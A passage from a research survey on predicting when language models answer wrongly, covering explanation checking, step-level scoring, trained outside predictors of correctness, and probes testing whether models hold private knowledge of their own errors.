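Suppose the model gets 75 of 100 answers right, and a checker finds errors in the explanations for 20 of the 25 wrong answers and 15 of the 75 right ones. Predicting that the flagged answers are wrong and the rest are right gives an accuracy of (20 + 60)/100 = 80%, five points higher than predicting that every answer is right. If the checker instead flags 23 of the right answers, accuracy falls to 72%, which is below that 75% baseline. The flags are still informative, since 52 of the 57 unflagged answers (91%) are right.

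### Factual and consistent explanations

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) developed this idea using three sets of 250 questions and four models, mainly InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

In the synthetic set, each question comes with eight short sentences about invented people. In one example, Richard is a governor, Nicholas is a musician, Matthew calls Richard and Tiffany calls Nicholas. Asked who calls a governor, the model answered Tiffany, explaining that Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls him. Questions in Adversarial HotpotQA require facts from two paragraphs and come with two more paragraphs that are misleading. The task in E-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

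An explanation counted as factual if it agreed with the text supplied with the question, and as consistent if the answer followed from it. The explanation about Tiffany is consistent but not factual. In a HotpotQA example, InstructGPT gave the right birth years for Andrew Johnson (1808) and George Atzerodt (1835), then answered that Atzerodt was older. That explanation is factual but inconsistent. The researchers used a program to apply both tests to the synthetic set and judged the other explanations by hand.

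The table gives the results for InstructGPT. Factuality "matches" when the explanation is factual and the answer is right, or when the explanation is not factual and the answer is wrong. Matches for consistency are defined the same way.

| Task and order | Answers right | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches | Consistency matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
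| Synthetic, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| E-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | Not judged | 98.8% | Not judged | 62.0% |

The top row supports the argument most strongly. Someone who knew only whether each explanation was factual could have correctly judged whether the answer was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% by assuming every answer was right. These percentages imply that 104 of the 113 wrong answers had a nonfactual explanation, compared with 17 of the 137 right ones.

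On HotpotQA, when the model explained before answering, about 48 of 51 nonfactual explanations came with a wrong answer. But about half of the wrong answers had factual explanations, so checking for factual errors would have missed them. On E-SNLI, nearly every explanation was consistent, and using consistency to predict correctness worked no better than assuming every answer was correct.

### Why the order matters

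On the synthetic task, moving the explanation in front of the answer cut the match from 89.6% to 66.5%. The match fell with all four models. The table shows the share of wrong answers that came with a nonfactual explanation, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-3 | 77% | 57% |
| InstructGPT | 92% | 42% |
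| text-davinci-002 | 85% | 49% |

A likely reason is that the order determines where the mistake ends up. A model that has already answered "Tiffany" will usually write an explanation that leads to Tiffany, and since Tiffany is wrong, something in the explanation has to be false. A model that explains first can state two true facts, about the wrong people or the right ones, and then give an answer that doesn't follow. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 95.2% of the time when it answered first and 64.8% when it explained first. When it explained first, about 60 of its 104 wrong answers came after a factual explanation, so checking the explanation's facts would not have caught them.

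Checking both properties should catch nearly all the wrong answers, whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, but it would also reject some right ones. With the explanation first, between 31 and 55 of InstructGPT's 146 right answers would fail at least one of the two checks.

The effect was much smaller on HotpotQA, where 59% of wrong answers had a nonfactual explanation when the answer came first and 51% did when the explanation came first. It is also unclear which order best describes current reasoning models. They reason before they answer, but they often write the explanation the user reads after reaching an answer.

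### Automating the check

On the synthetic task, a program can check explanations perfectly, because each consists of two statements that should match sentences in the question word for word. Ye and Durrett checked InstructGPT's five most likely answers in turn and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

For the other two sets, they used word overlap as a stand-in for factuality. On HotpotQA, the score of an explanation sentence E is the largest share of its words that appears in any one source paragraph P:

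v(E) = max |E ∩ P| / |E|

The whole explanation gets the score of its worst sentence. This measure is crude, because a ten-word sentence with only the year wrong can still score 0.9.

A small calibrator then combines the overlap score v with the model's own answer probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1, and the calibrator learns W and b from a few dozen graded answers. On E-SNLI, the adjusted probabilities can change which answer has the highest probability, so Ye and Durrett measured accuracy, which was 59.4% without a calibrator.

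| Graded examples | Calibrator with probabilities alone | Calibrator with probabilities and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| 64 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 96 | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 68.5% |

Most of the improvement came from calibrating the probabilities, and the explanation added about three points once there were enough examples. On HotpotQA, the area under the coverage–accuracy curve rose from 64.4 with the model's probability alone to 68.8 with overlap added and 64 graded examples. The gains are modest, as one might expect from counting shared words. All four models were superseded long ago, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how well it works today.

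### Averaging over several explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, dropped the source text and had the model assess its own explanations. Their method starts by sampling N explanations for a question q. For each explanation eₙ, the model sees the question as a premise and judges whether the explanation is correct given that premise. The probability of "true" is the entailment score ρₙ. The model then reads the question together with the explanation and gives a probability to each possible answer a. The final confidence is a weighted average:

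P(a | q) = Σ (ρₙ / Σρ) × P(a | q, eₙ)

Here is how this might go for the newborn question, with three explanations and invented numbers.

| Explanation | Entailment score | Weight | P(A) | P(D) | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defects fit DiGeorge syndrome | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.570 |
| Lithium malforms the tricuspid valve | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.013 |
| Alcohol caused the defects | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
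| Total | 1.5 | 1.000 | | | 0.650 |

The confidence in A is 0.65, and the same sum for D gives 0.28. With equal weights, A would get 0.50 and D 0.37. The weights help here because the model rates the explanations that lead to other answers as less likely to be correct. If it had rated the lithium explanation above the DiGeorge one, the weights would have moved the confidence in the wrong direction.

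Becker and Soatto used five explanations per question and compared the method with several of the model's own signals. The AUROCs below are for MedQA, from 250 questions for GPT-3.5 and 100 for GPT-4.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.591 | 0.679 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.768 | 0.814 |
| Consistency over reasoned answers | 0.781 | 0.830 |
| Stable explanations | 0.798 | 0.818 |
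| Stable explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.794 | 0.908 |

The high score of 0.908 comes from a test in which GPT-4 got only about 18 of the 100 questions wrong. The version with the simpler prompt did slightly worse than consistency, and the gains for GPT-3.5 are small.

It is also doubtful that much of the gain comes from judging the explanations. When the researchers weighted every explanation equally, GPT-3.5's AUROC on MedQA fell only from 0.798 to 0.778, and the average across their five datasets fell from 0.811 to 0.805. Most of the gain seems to come from seeing which answers the explanations lead to, which makes the method closer to a refined form of repeated sampling than to fact-checking.

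Becker and Soatto also varied the order and found that explanations worked better when written before the answer. The AUROC on MedQA was 0.798 with the explanation first and 0.743 with the answer first, and putting the explanation first also worked better on the other four datasets. Ye and Durrett found the opposite on the synthetic task, but the two methods use explanations differently. An explanation written to justify an answer already given may have to misstate facts, which helps someone who can compare it with a source. It will also tend to lead back to the same answer, so it adds little information about what else the model might have concluded.

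### Confidence in the explanation

A simpler approach is to measure how confident the model is in its explanation. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju asked GPT models to rate their own explanations on math word problems and commonsense questions (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, 2023). The ratings averaged 94.46% and varied so little that they were almost no help in telling good explanations from bad ones.

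The researchers then collected several explanations for each question, either by rewording the question ten ways or by sampling five responses to the same wording, and measured how much the explanations agreed. For two step-by-step explanations, agreement is the number of steps that have a match in the other explanation, divided by the total number of steps in both. If two of three steps in one explanation and three of four in the other have a match, agreement is 5/7, or about 0.71.

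Tanneru and colleagues conclude that right answers come with more stable explanations, but their statistical tests give this only limited support. They ran ten comparisons for each of two models, covering five datasets of 100 questions each and both ways of producing the explanations. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten differences was significant at the 5% level. For InstructGPT, four were, all on math word problems. Agreement between explanations may help on some tasks, but like agreement between answers, it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

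### Looking for a hypothesis that would justify the claim

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. In *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, Galitsky (2026) applies it to claims that a source text doesn't directly support. The method tries to separate reasonable inferences from made-up claims by identifying what else would have to be true.

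The method first splits the explanation into short units and gives more weight to those that carry the main argument. For each claim, it measures information gain, which is how far the claim moves the probabilities away from what the source supports. If the response treats a claim as certain and the source gives it a probability of ε, the gain is log₂(1/ε), or 13.3 bits when ε = 0.0001.

The program then searches for an added hypothesis that would make the claim follow from the source. Elaborate hypotheses take more bits than common, simple ones, and web search counts give a rough estimate of the number. If no hypothesis with a low bit count makes the claim follow, the program marks the claim as a hallucination. Finally, in a step called counter-abduction, the program generates rival hypotheses and rejects the explanation if one of them accounts for the same facts in fewer bits.

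Galitsky's example is the belief that walking in cold water causes gout attacks because cold makes uric acid crystallize. The explanation is short and sounds plausible, but gout flares depend on several interacting factors. A detector that flags only unusual statements could easily accept this explanation.

The full method detected hallucinated explanations with an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 on four datasets, and 0.88 on the medical one. Classical abduction without the probabilities averaged 0.63, and information gain alone averaged 0.71. Flagging every explanation would have scored about 0.46 to 0.57, because 30–40% of the explanations contained errors.

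Galitsky started from correct items and inserted errors only into the explanations. The test therefore shows that a program with a source text can find certain kinds of planted error, but not that finding them predicts a wrong answer. Anyone who rejected an answer because its explanation was flagged would have rejected a right answer. On a subset of right answers with oversimplified reasons, the method's F1 was only 0.52. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own.

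### Scoring the reasoning step by step

Recent work examines the reasoning step by step instead of giving the whole explanation one score. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step, add the words "Final Answer:" and read the probability the model gives each option. These probabilities show how strongly the reasoning so far points to the answer the model eventually gave.

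Suppose two pieces of reasoning both end in A. After each of four steps, one gives A probabilities of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, and the other gives 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.98. Their final probabilities are identical, but the averages are 0.75 and 0.38. The reasoning that jumped to A at the end gets the lower score. The best version of the method is a weighted average that counts later steps more:

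score = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(βi/T)

Here qᵢ is the probability of the final answer after step i, T is the number of steps and β sets how quickly the weights grow.

Across four multiple-choice benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Simply counting the steps at which the final answer ranked first gave 0.65 to 0.79 for Qwen and 0.77 to 0.87 for Llama. The method needs only one response, plus one short pass through the model for each step, but it requires fixed answer options and access to token probabilities.

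Yu and colleagues don't compare their method with using only the probability of the answer letter after the complete reasoning. That probability might do nearly as well by itself, because performance levelled off at β values of about 5 to 10, and with five steps and β = 10, the last step gets 86% of the weight. The token-probability baselines they report average over the whole text instead. The method also doesn't check whether the steps are true, so reasoning that moves steadily from a false premise to a wrong answer would score well.

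Other researchers do check the steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as finding the first wrong step in a solution, and tests models on two collections of math solutions in which people have marked that step. Even a perfect list of wrong steps would not identify wrong answers perfectly, because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when models explicitly checked and corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

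The best recent evidence that errors in reasoning accompany wrong answers comes from physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models marked the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. All 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with a right answer. Predicting a wrong answer whenever the solution contained an error, and a right answer otherwise, would therefore have been correct in 213 of 237 cases (90%), compared with 65% for predicting that every answer was right.

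The match is almost the same as in Ye and Durrett's best case, with far stronger models and harder questions. But the people and models who marked the errors had access to the right answers. Anyone who knows a solution is wrong will keep looking until they find the mistake, and may read a solution with the right answer less closely.

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models look for errors without giving them the right answer. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. Chance performance is 0.5. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, while the other six scored between 0.525 and 0.644. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions, but only because it flagged nearly every solution.

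Fable 5 flagged about 83% of the solutions with wrong answers and only 4% of those with no errors. The published rates imply that rejecting every solution it flagged would correctly predict whether the answer was right about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for accepting every solution. So a strong enough checker can make this approach work on difficult questions without the answer key.

It is less clear that such a checker works by judging the reasoning. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models solutions with a wrong answer and told them that the answer was known to be correct. Fable 5 now flagged 19% of them. In 177 cases, a model had earlier correctly identified the first wrong step, and in 98 of these it now passed the whole solution. The answer a checker treats as correct strongly affects what it finds in the explanation. A checker without the key may therefore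 flag a step partly because it has worked out a different answer. Its flags can still predict wrong answers well, but the useful information then comes from the checker's own attempt at the question, and comparing the two answers might be simpler.

### The need for something to check against

The main difficulty with this approach is that a reader needs something to check each claim against. Ye and Durrett could test factuality because the relevant text came with each question. They didn't test it on E-SNLI, where the explanations rely on common knowledge that the question doesn't contain. Galitsky's method also requires a source text. In mathematics and physics, a reader can check many steps against the ones before them. But an explanation of a diagnosis depends on outside facts, and exam questions and ordinary chatbot queries rarely come with a text that contains those facts.

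One way around this is to search for a source to check the explanation against. The search can return the wrong passage or nothing useful, and a passage good enough to verify the explanation may also answer the question directly. The explanation would still help by showing what to look up. A page on DiGeorge syndrome is easier to find once a model has named the syndrome than from a list of birth defects.

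The alternative is to rely on a model's own knowledge, as Becker and Soatto do. This works best when the checker has more knowledge than the model that answered. If both learned the same misconception, the checker will accept the false reason as true. The errors a model repeats every time are probably the ones other models are most likely to share. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by supplying reference explanations, as in a test on a prosthodontics exam, but nobody has such explanations for a new question.

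## The case for outside predictors trained on past answers

Anyone with an answer key can record how a model did on past questions. On one view, this record is the best basis for predicting whether the model's other answers are correct, and the model has no special advantage in predicting its own mistakes. A different model that has learned from the same record should therefore predict them at least as well.

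The idea is slightly older than ChatGPT. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, complained that researchers reduce test results to an average and discard the detail. They proposed using the individual results to train an "assessor", which estimates

R̂(r | π, μ)

where π describes the AI system, μ describes the problem and r is the result. They suggested that every deployed system should come with one.

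An assessor can be simple. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one that averages numerical representations of the words in a question and passes the result to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Another is a language model trained on the text of the questions. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes earlier work in which a small outside model screened out almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger model ran. How useful this is depends on how many of the larger model's successes were also screened out.

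Assessors see only the question, whereas more recent predictors also read the answer.

### Learning from eight models' records

Xiao and colleagues first build what they call correctness datasets. A model answers thousands of benchmark questions in its own words, and a second language model, which has the answer key, marks each response right or wrong. Each entry consists of a question, a response and a mark. The researchers build 18 of these datasets from ten open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using MMLU and a set of trivia questions.

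The predictor is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each training example contains the name of the model that answered, the question, the response, a query about whether the response is correct, and a final "yes" or "no". Training penalizes the predictor only on the probability it gives to the right final word. The penalty is the same logarithmic one used in the first stage of training language models, so the scores should be calibrated. In practice, calibration depended on the number of examples between weight updates. For a predictor of one Qwen model's answers, the expected calibration error was 0.025 with updates after every 16 examples, 0.146 with updates after every example and 0.102 with updates after every 128.

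Xiao and colleagues trained two types of predictor, each with three kinds of input. A "specific" predictor learns from about 10,000 answers by one model, while the "general" predictor learns from the combined records of eight models. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Meta's Llama3.1-8B answered MMLU questions correctly.

| What the predictor sees | Specific predictor | General predictor |
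|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

From the question alone, the predictor can learn which topics Llama tends to get wrong. If it also sees the answer letter, it can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether that letter is right. The full response adds the reasoning and the wording, such as whether Llama wrote "I believe the answer is 4" or just "4". Each addition improves the predictions. The general predictor also does better than the specific one when given only the question, which suggests that many of the same questions are hard for different models.

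The next table compares these predictors with methods that need no training. In the third row, Qwen3-32B, a larger model, receives the five most similar questions from the target model's record, along with the responses and their marks, before it outputs its confidence.

| Predictor | Llama3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama3.1-8B: ECE | Gemma3-27B: AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
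| Confidence stated by Qwen3-32B | 0.833 | 0.161 | 0.725 | 0.166 |
| The same, with five similar past answers | 0.862 | 0.103 | 0.796 | 0.119 |
| Trained on the target's record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Trained on eight records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

A record of the model's past answers helps even when the predictor only reads a few entries from it, at least if the predictor is large enough. Qwen3-8B did not benefit from reading five examples.

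The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many answers as each specific one. Longer training does not explain its lead, because specific predictors trained until they began to overfit reached only 0.894, while a general predictor trained the same way reached 0.912. The greater variety of answers may well explain the lead, but the method is meant to provide that variety.

The general predictor also worked on models whose records it had never seen. Its AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.877 and 0.876. A general predictor also beat model-specific ones on Spider, a test of writing database queries, but its training data included the records of both models it was tested on.

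The gain can be large for someone deciding which answers to use. At a 5% error rate among the answers kept, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a specific predictor. Llama's confidence was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.584 for P(True). Measured by accuracy, the gain over accepting every answer is smaller, at 4.8 percentage points for Gemma3-27B, 3.9 for Llama3-70B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the three.

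It is less clear how much of this comes from knowing a particular model's history. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the version that is given only the question and the answer letter, because the style of a full response might reveal which model wrote it. Removing the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. So the general predictor seems to learn mainly which questions are hard for language models and how to check an answer against its own knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter predictor may therefore struggle with questions far beyond its knowledge, where it would have to rely on the difficulty of the question and the style of the response.

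### Predicting oneself and predicting others

If a model had private information about its own correctness, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so the training method should not have favored either one. These are the AUROCs on MMLU.

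| Predictor | Whose answers | Question only | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When given the full response, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes much better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%, and a model that can answer a question correctly can also detect a wrong answer to it from any model.

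They removed the response to take away that advantage. Qwen then predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. But assuming that Llama is always right gives 78.3%, so these accuracies would be unlikely to reveal private knowledge even if it existed. The AUROCs are more informative. Given only the question, the two models averaged 0.755 when predicting themselves and about 0.743 when predicting each other. Averaging cancels out the effect of one model being the better predictor or the easier target. Two similar comparisons between smaller models also favor self-prediction, by 0.009 and 0.005. An AUROC from about 3,500 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so all three differences could be due to chance, though they are also compatible with a little private knowledge.

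Training might also have erased an advantage the models had. Xiao and colleagues therefore had five smaller models judge one another's full responses without training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It scored 0.844 on Mistral-7B's answers, while Mistral-7B scored 0.633 on its own answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest score, 0.794, was on its own answers.

A model may be a poor judge of its own work partly because it is too lenient. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in an answer was generally higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the user proposed it, whether or not the answer was right. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

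Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar advantage for outside records in models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One test compared ways to predict a model's results in each of several subjects. The average results of the other models had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's actual results, compared with 0.43 for the model's own forecasts, which it made after seeing the exact questions.

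This test involves predicting success rates by subject, which is easier than judging single answers. Blandfort and Pawar also estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model. They point out that when so little behavior is model-specific, failing to find self-knowledge is weak evidence that models lack it. The same problem could affect any test in which models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

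### Moving to new subjects

A predictor trained on past answers is most useful if it still works when the questions change. Xiao and colleagues took the general predictor trained on MMLU and tested it on trivia.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Specific, trained on trivia | 0.844 | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| General, trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.896 | 0.105 |
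| General, recalibrated on trivia | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The general predictor ranked the trivia answers as well as the predictor trained on trivia did, but its probabilities were inaccurate. The researchers corrected them by fitting a smooth curve that mapped the old scores to the observed success rates, using 5% of the trivia data. Five percent of one of these datasets is still around 700 graded answers.

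Probes on a model's activations seem to lose more accuracy when the subject changes. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that these probes often work by recognizing the kind of question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that detects history questions will predict many of its errors. A probe can also detect two-option questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing. It can also learn the faults of the answer key. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong, and the probe learns to expect errors on questions of that type.

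To measure this effect, Seo and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the output of a text encoder, a program that turns a question into a list of numbers. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it stores few facts, and it has no access to the model. A classifier trained on its output still predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

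The highest of these figures came from ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts. The table shows the ParaRel results when the training and test questions came from different subject areas.

| Signal | Shared subject areas | Separate subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text encoder | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

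The probe lost much of its apparent skill, but its lead over the text encoder rose from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. It probably overstates that awareness, because a larger outside model could learn much from the question that a tiny encoder misses, such as how obscure a person is. The last row better supports the view that a model's own signals show when it is right. Llama's confidence held up better than the probe when the prompt restricted Llama to a single word.

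Some probes transfer to datasets they weren't trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other tests of knowledge better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on mathematics. The researchers take the transfer as a sign that the probes detect more than the quirks of one dataset. But what they detect may not be information available only inside the model, because obscure facts are hard for every model and in every dataset.

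A probe that reads the activations at the end of an answer may transfer because it detects the model's opinion of that answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tried to separate this opinion from correctness. Four open models answered math problems and questions about film actors, with several attempts at each question. Lu kept the questions that had both a right and a wrong answer, and asked the model whether it believed each one. To separate opinion from correctness, Lu used the right answers that the model confidently rejected and the wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

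Lu then built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. If the probe detected correctness, it should have given higher scores to the right answers that the model rejected. In all eight comparisons, it gave higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Lu chose these cases because the model's opinion conflicted with the correct answer, so the result doesn't mean that such probes usually fail, since a model's opinion is often right. But if the transferable part of the signal is an opinion, a more accurate model's opinion should predict correctness at least as well.

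### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual comparisons can hide private knowledge. They recorded the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters after each question and before any answer, and trained linear probes on them. One probe used Llama's activations to predict whether Llama would be right, and others used Gemma's or Qwen's activations on the same question to predict whether Llama would be right.

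On ordinary test questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's, which matches the results of Xiao and colleagues. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. An outside probe could therefore do well by predicting whether the model it reads would answer correctly.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
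|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 60 | 10 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a probe on B's activations predicts perfectly whether B will be right and contains no other information. When used to predict whether A will be right, it is correct on 80 of the 100 questions and has an AUROC of 0.76. If a probe on A's activations also had an AUROC of 0.76, A would appear to have no private knowledge, even though each model might have a good deal of knowledge about itself.

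Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The example has 20 such questions, and using B's result to predict A's would be wrong on all of them.

The researchers trained the probes on all the training questions and applied the restriction only in testing. Retraining them on the restricted group would have brought the shortcut back in reverse. Within that group, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe could use B's activations to predict B's failures, count each one as a success for A and score perfectly, again with no information about A.

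The table shows the AUROC of a probe on the model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations. The figures are averages over layers and come from a version of the experiment that included a fourth, larger model. TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, and MATH contains competition math problems.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
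|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Every model's own activations gave the better prediction on the factual disagreements in these two datasets, and all eight differences are statistically significant. The advantage was less consistent on a third factual dataset and absent in mathematics.

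Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. If the outside probe scores 0.50, the model's own probe would score 0.525. The published figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.48 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements, where 0.5 is chance, or about 0.53 to 0.61 with the best layer instead of the average. The private signal appears to be real but is far too weak for a user to rely on when deciding which of two disagreeing models to believe.

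The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because a probe on B's activations gets A's result backward on these questions to the extent that it tracks B's success. An advantage here may therefore be larger than the improvement a user would see on ordinary questions, where the advantage was close to zero. It still suggests that the activations contain something specific to each model, since two probes reading only the shared difficulty of the question should do about equally well.

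In the factual tasks, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew. This pattern is consistent with the probe detecting whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. Two models with different training data may differ in whether they can retrieve an actor's birthplace, and nothing in the question shows which one can. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can identify from the problem itself.

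Even in factual tasks, much of the signal that probes use comes from the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

### Separating the two views

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues showed that a predictor trained on other models' answers can match or beat one trained on a model's own answers, and that a predictor's knowledge of the subject matters more than whether it is the model being predicted. This makes outside predictors the better practical choice when there are enough graded answers, but it doesn't rule out that a model has a small private signal about its own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues have good evidence for such a signal in factual recall, but they haven't shown that it would improve a strong outside predictor.

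They compared each model's activations with another's, while Xiao and colleagues gave their predictor only text. A more decisive experiment would start with a general predictor that sees the full response and has been trained on the target model's past answers. Researchers would then add either the target's activations or, as a control, another model's activations on the same text. If only the target's activations improved predictions on ordinary new questions, they would contain useful private information. If both helped equally, the benefit would come from having a second model process the text.

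*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) reports that a small component that reads a model's internal activity judged partly finished math solutions more accurately than an outside reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. But reward models don't learn from the past answers of the particular model they are judging, so the two predictors differed in training as well as in access to internal activity. The apparent conflict with the absence of a private signal in mathematics may therefore come from the difference in training.

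The experiment would also need to distinguish self-knowledge from resemblance. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that models estimate the distribution of their own outputs better than other models do (p = 0.021). This gives some support to privileged access, although predicting what a model will say is a different task from predicting whether it will be right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a competing explanation, that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. Researchers could check this by adding the activations of a closely related model, such as one with the same original training but different later training. If those activations helped almost as much as the target's own, little of the signal would be private to the target.

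They would also have to rule out clues in the question itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the task so that the meaning of the input no longer revealed the answer, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

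Detecting an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC would require a test several times larger than the 3,500 answers that Xiao and colleagues used. It would also require access to the model's activations. The developers of the leading commercial models do not give the public this access, so they would have to run the experiment on their strongest models themselves.

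## The case that some errors cannot be predicted

Every method so far relies on some difference between right and wrong answers, whether in the model's activations, its explanations or its past record. Some errors may leave no difference that can be detected from the model itself.

### False associations

A model trained on many pages linking Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such an error comes from the same internal process as a correct fact, because in both cases the model recalls what it associates with Obama. The paper's example of a correct fact based on this association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, since he taught there and studied elsewhere. When the prompt names someone obscure, such as Brenda Johnston, the model has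 nothing to recall, so its answer is a guess and its internal activity looks different.

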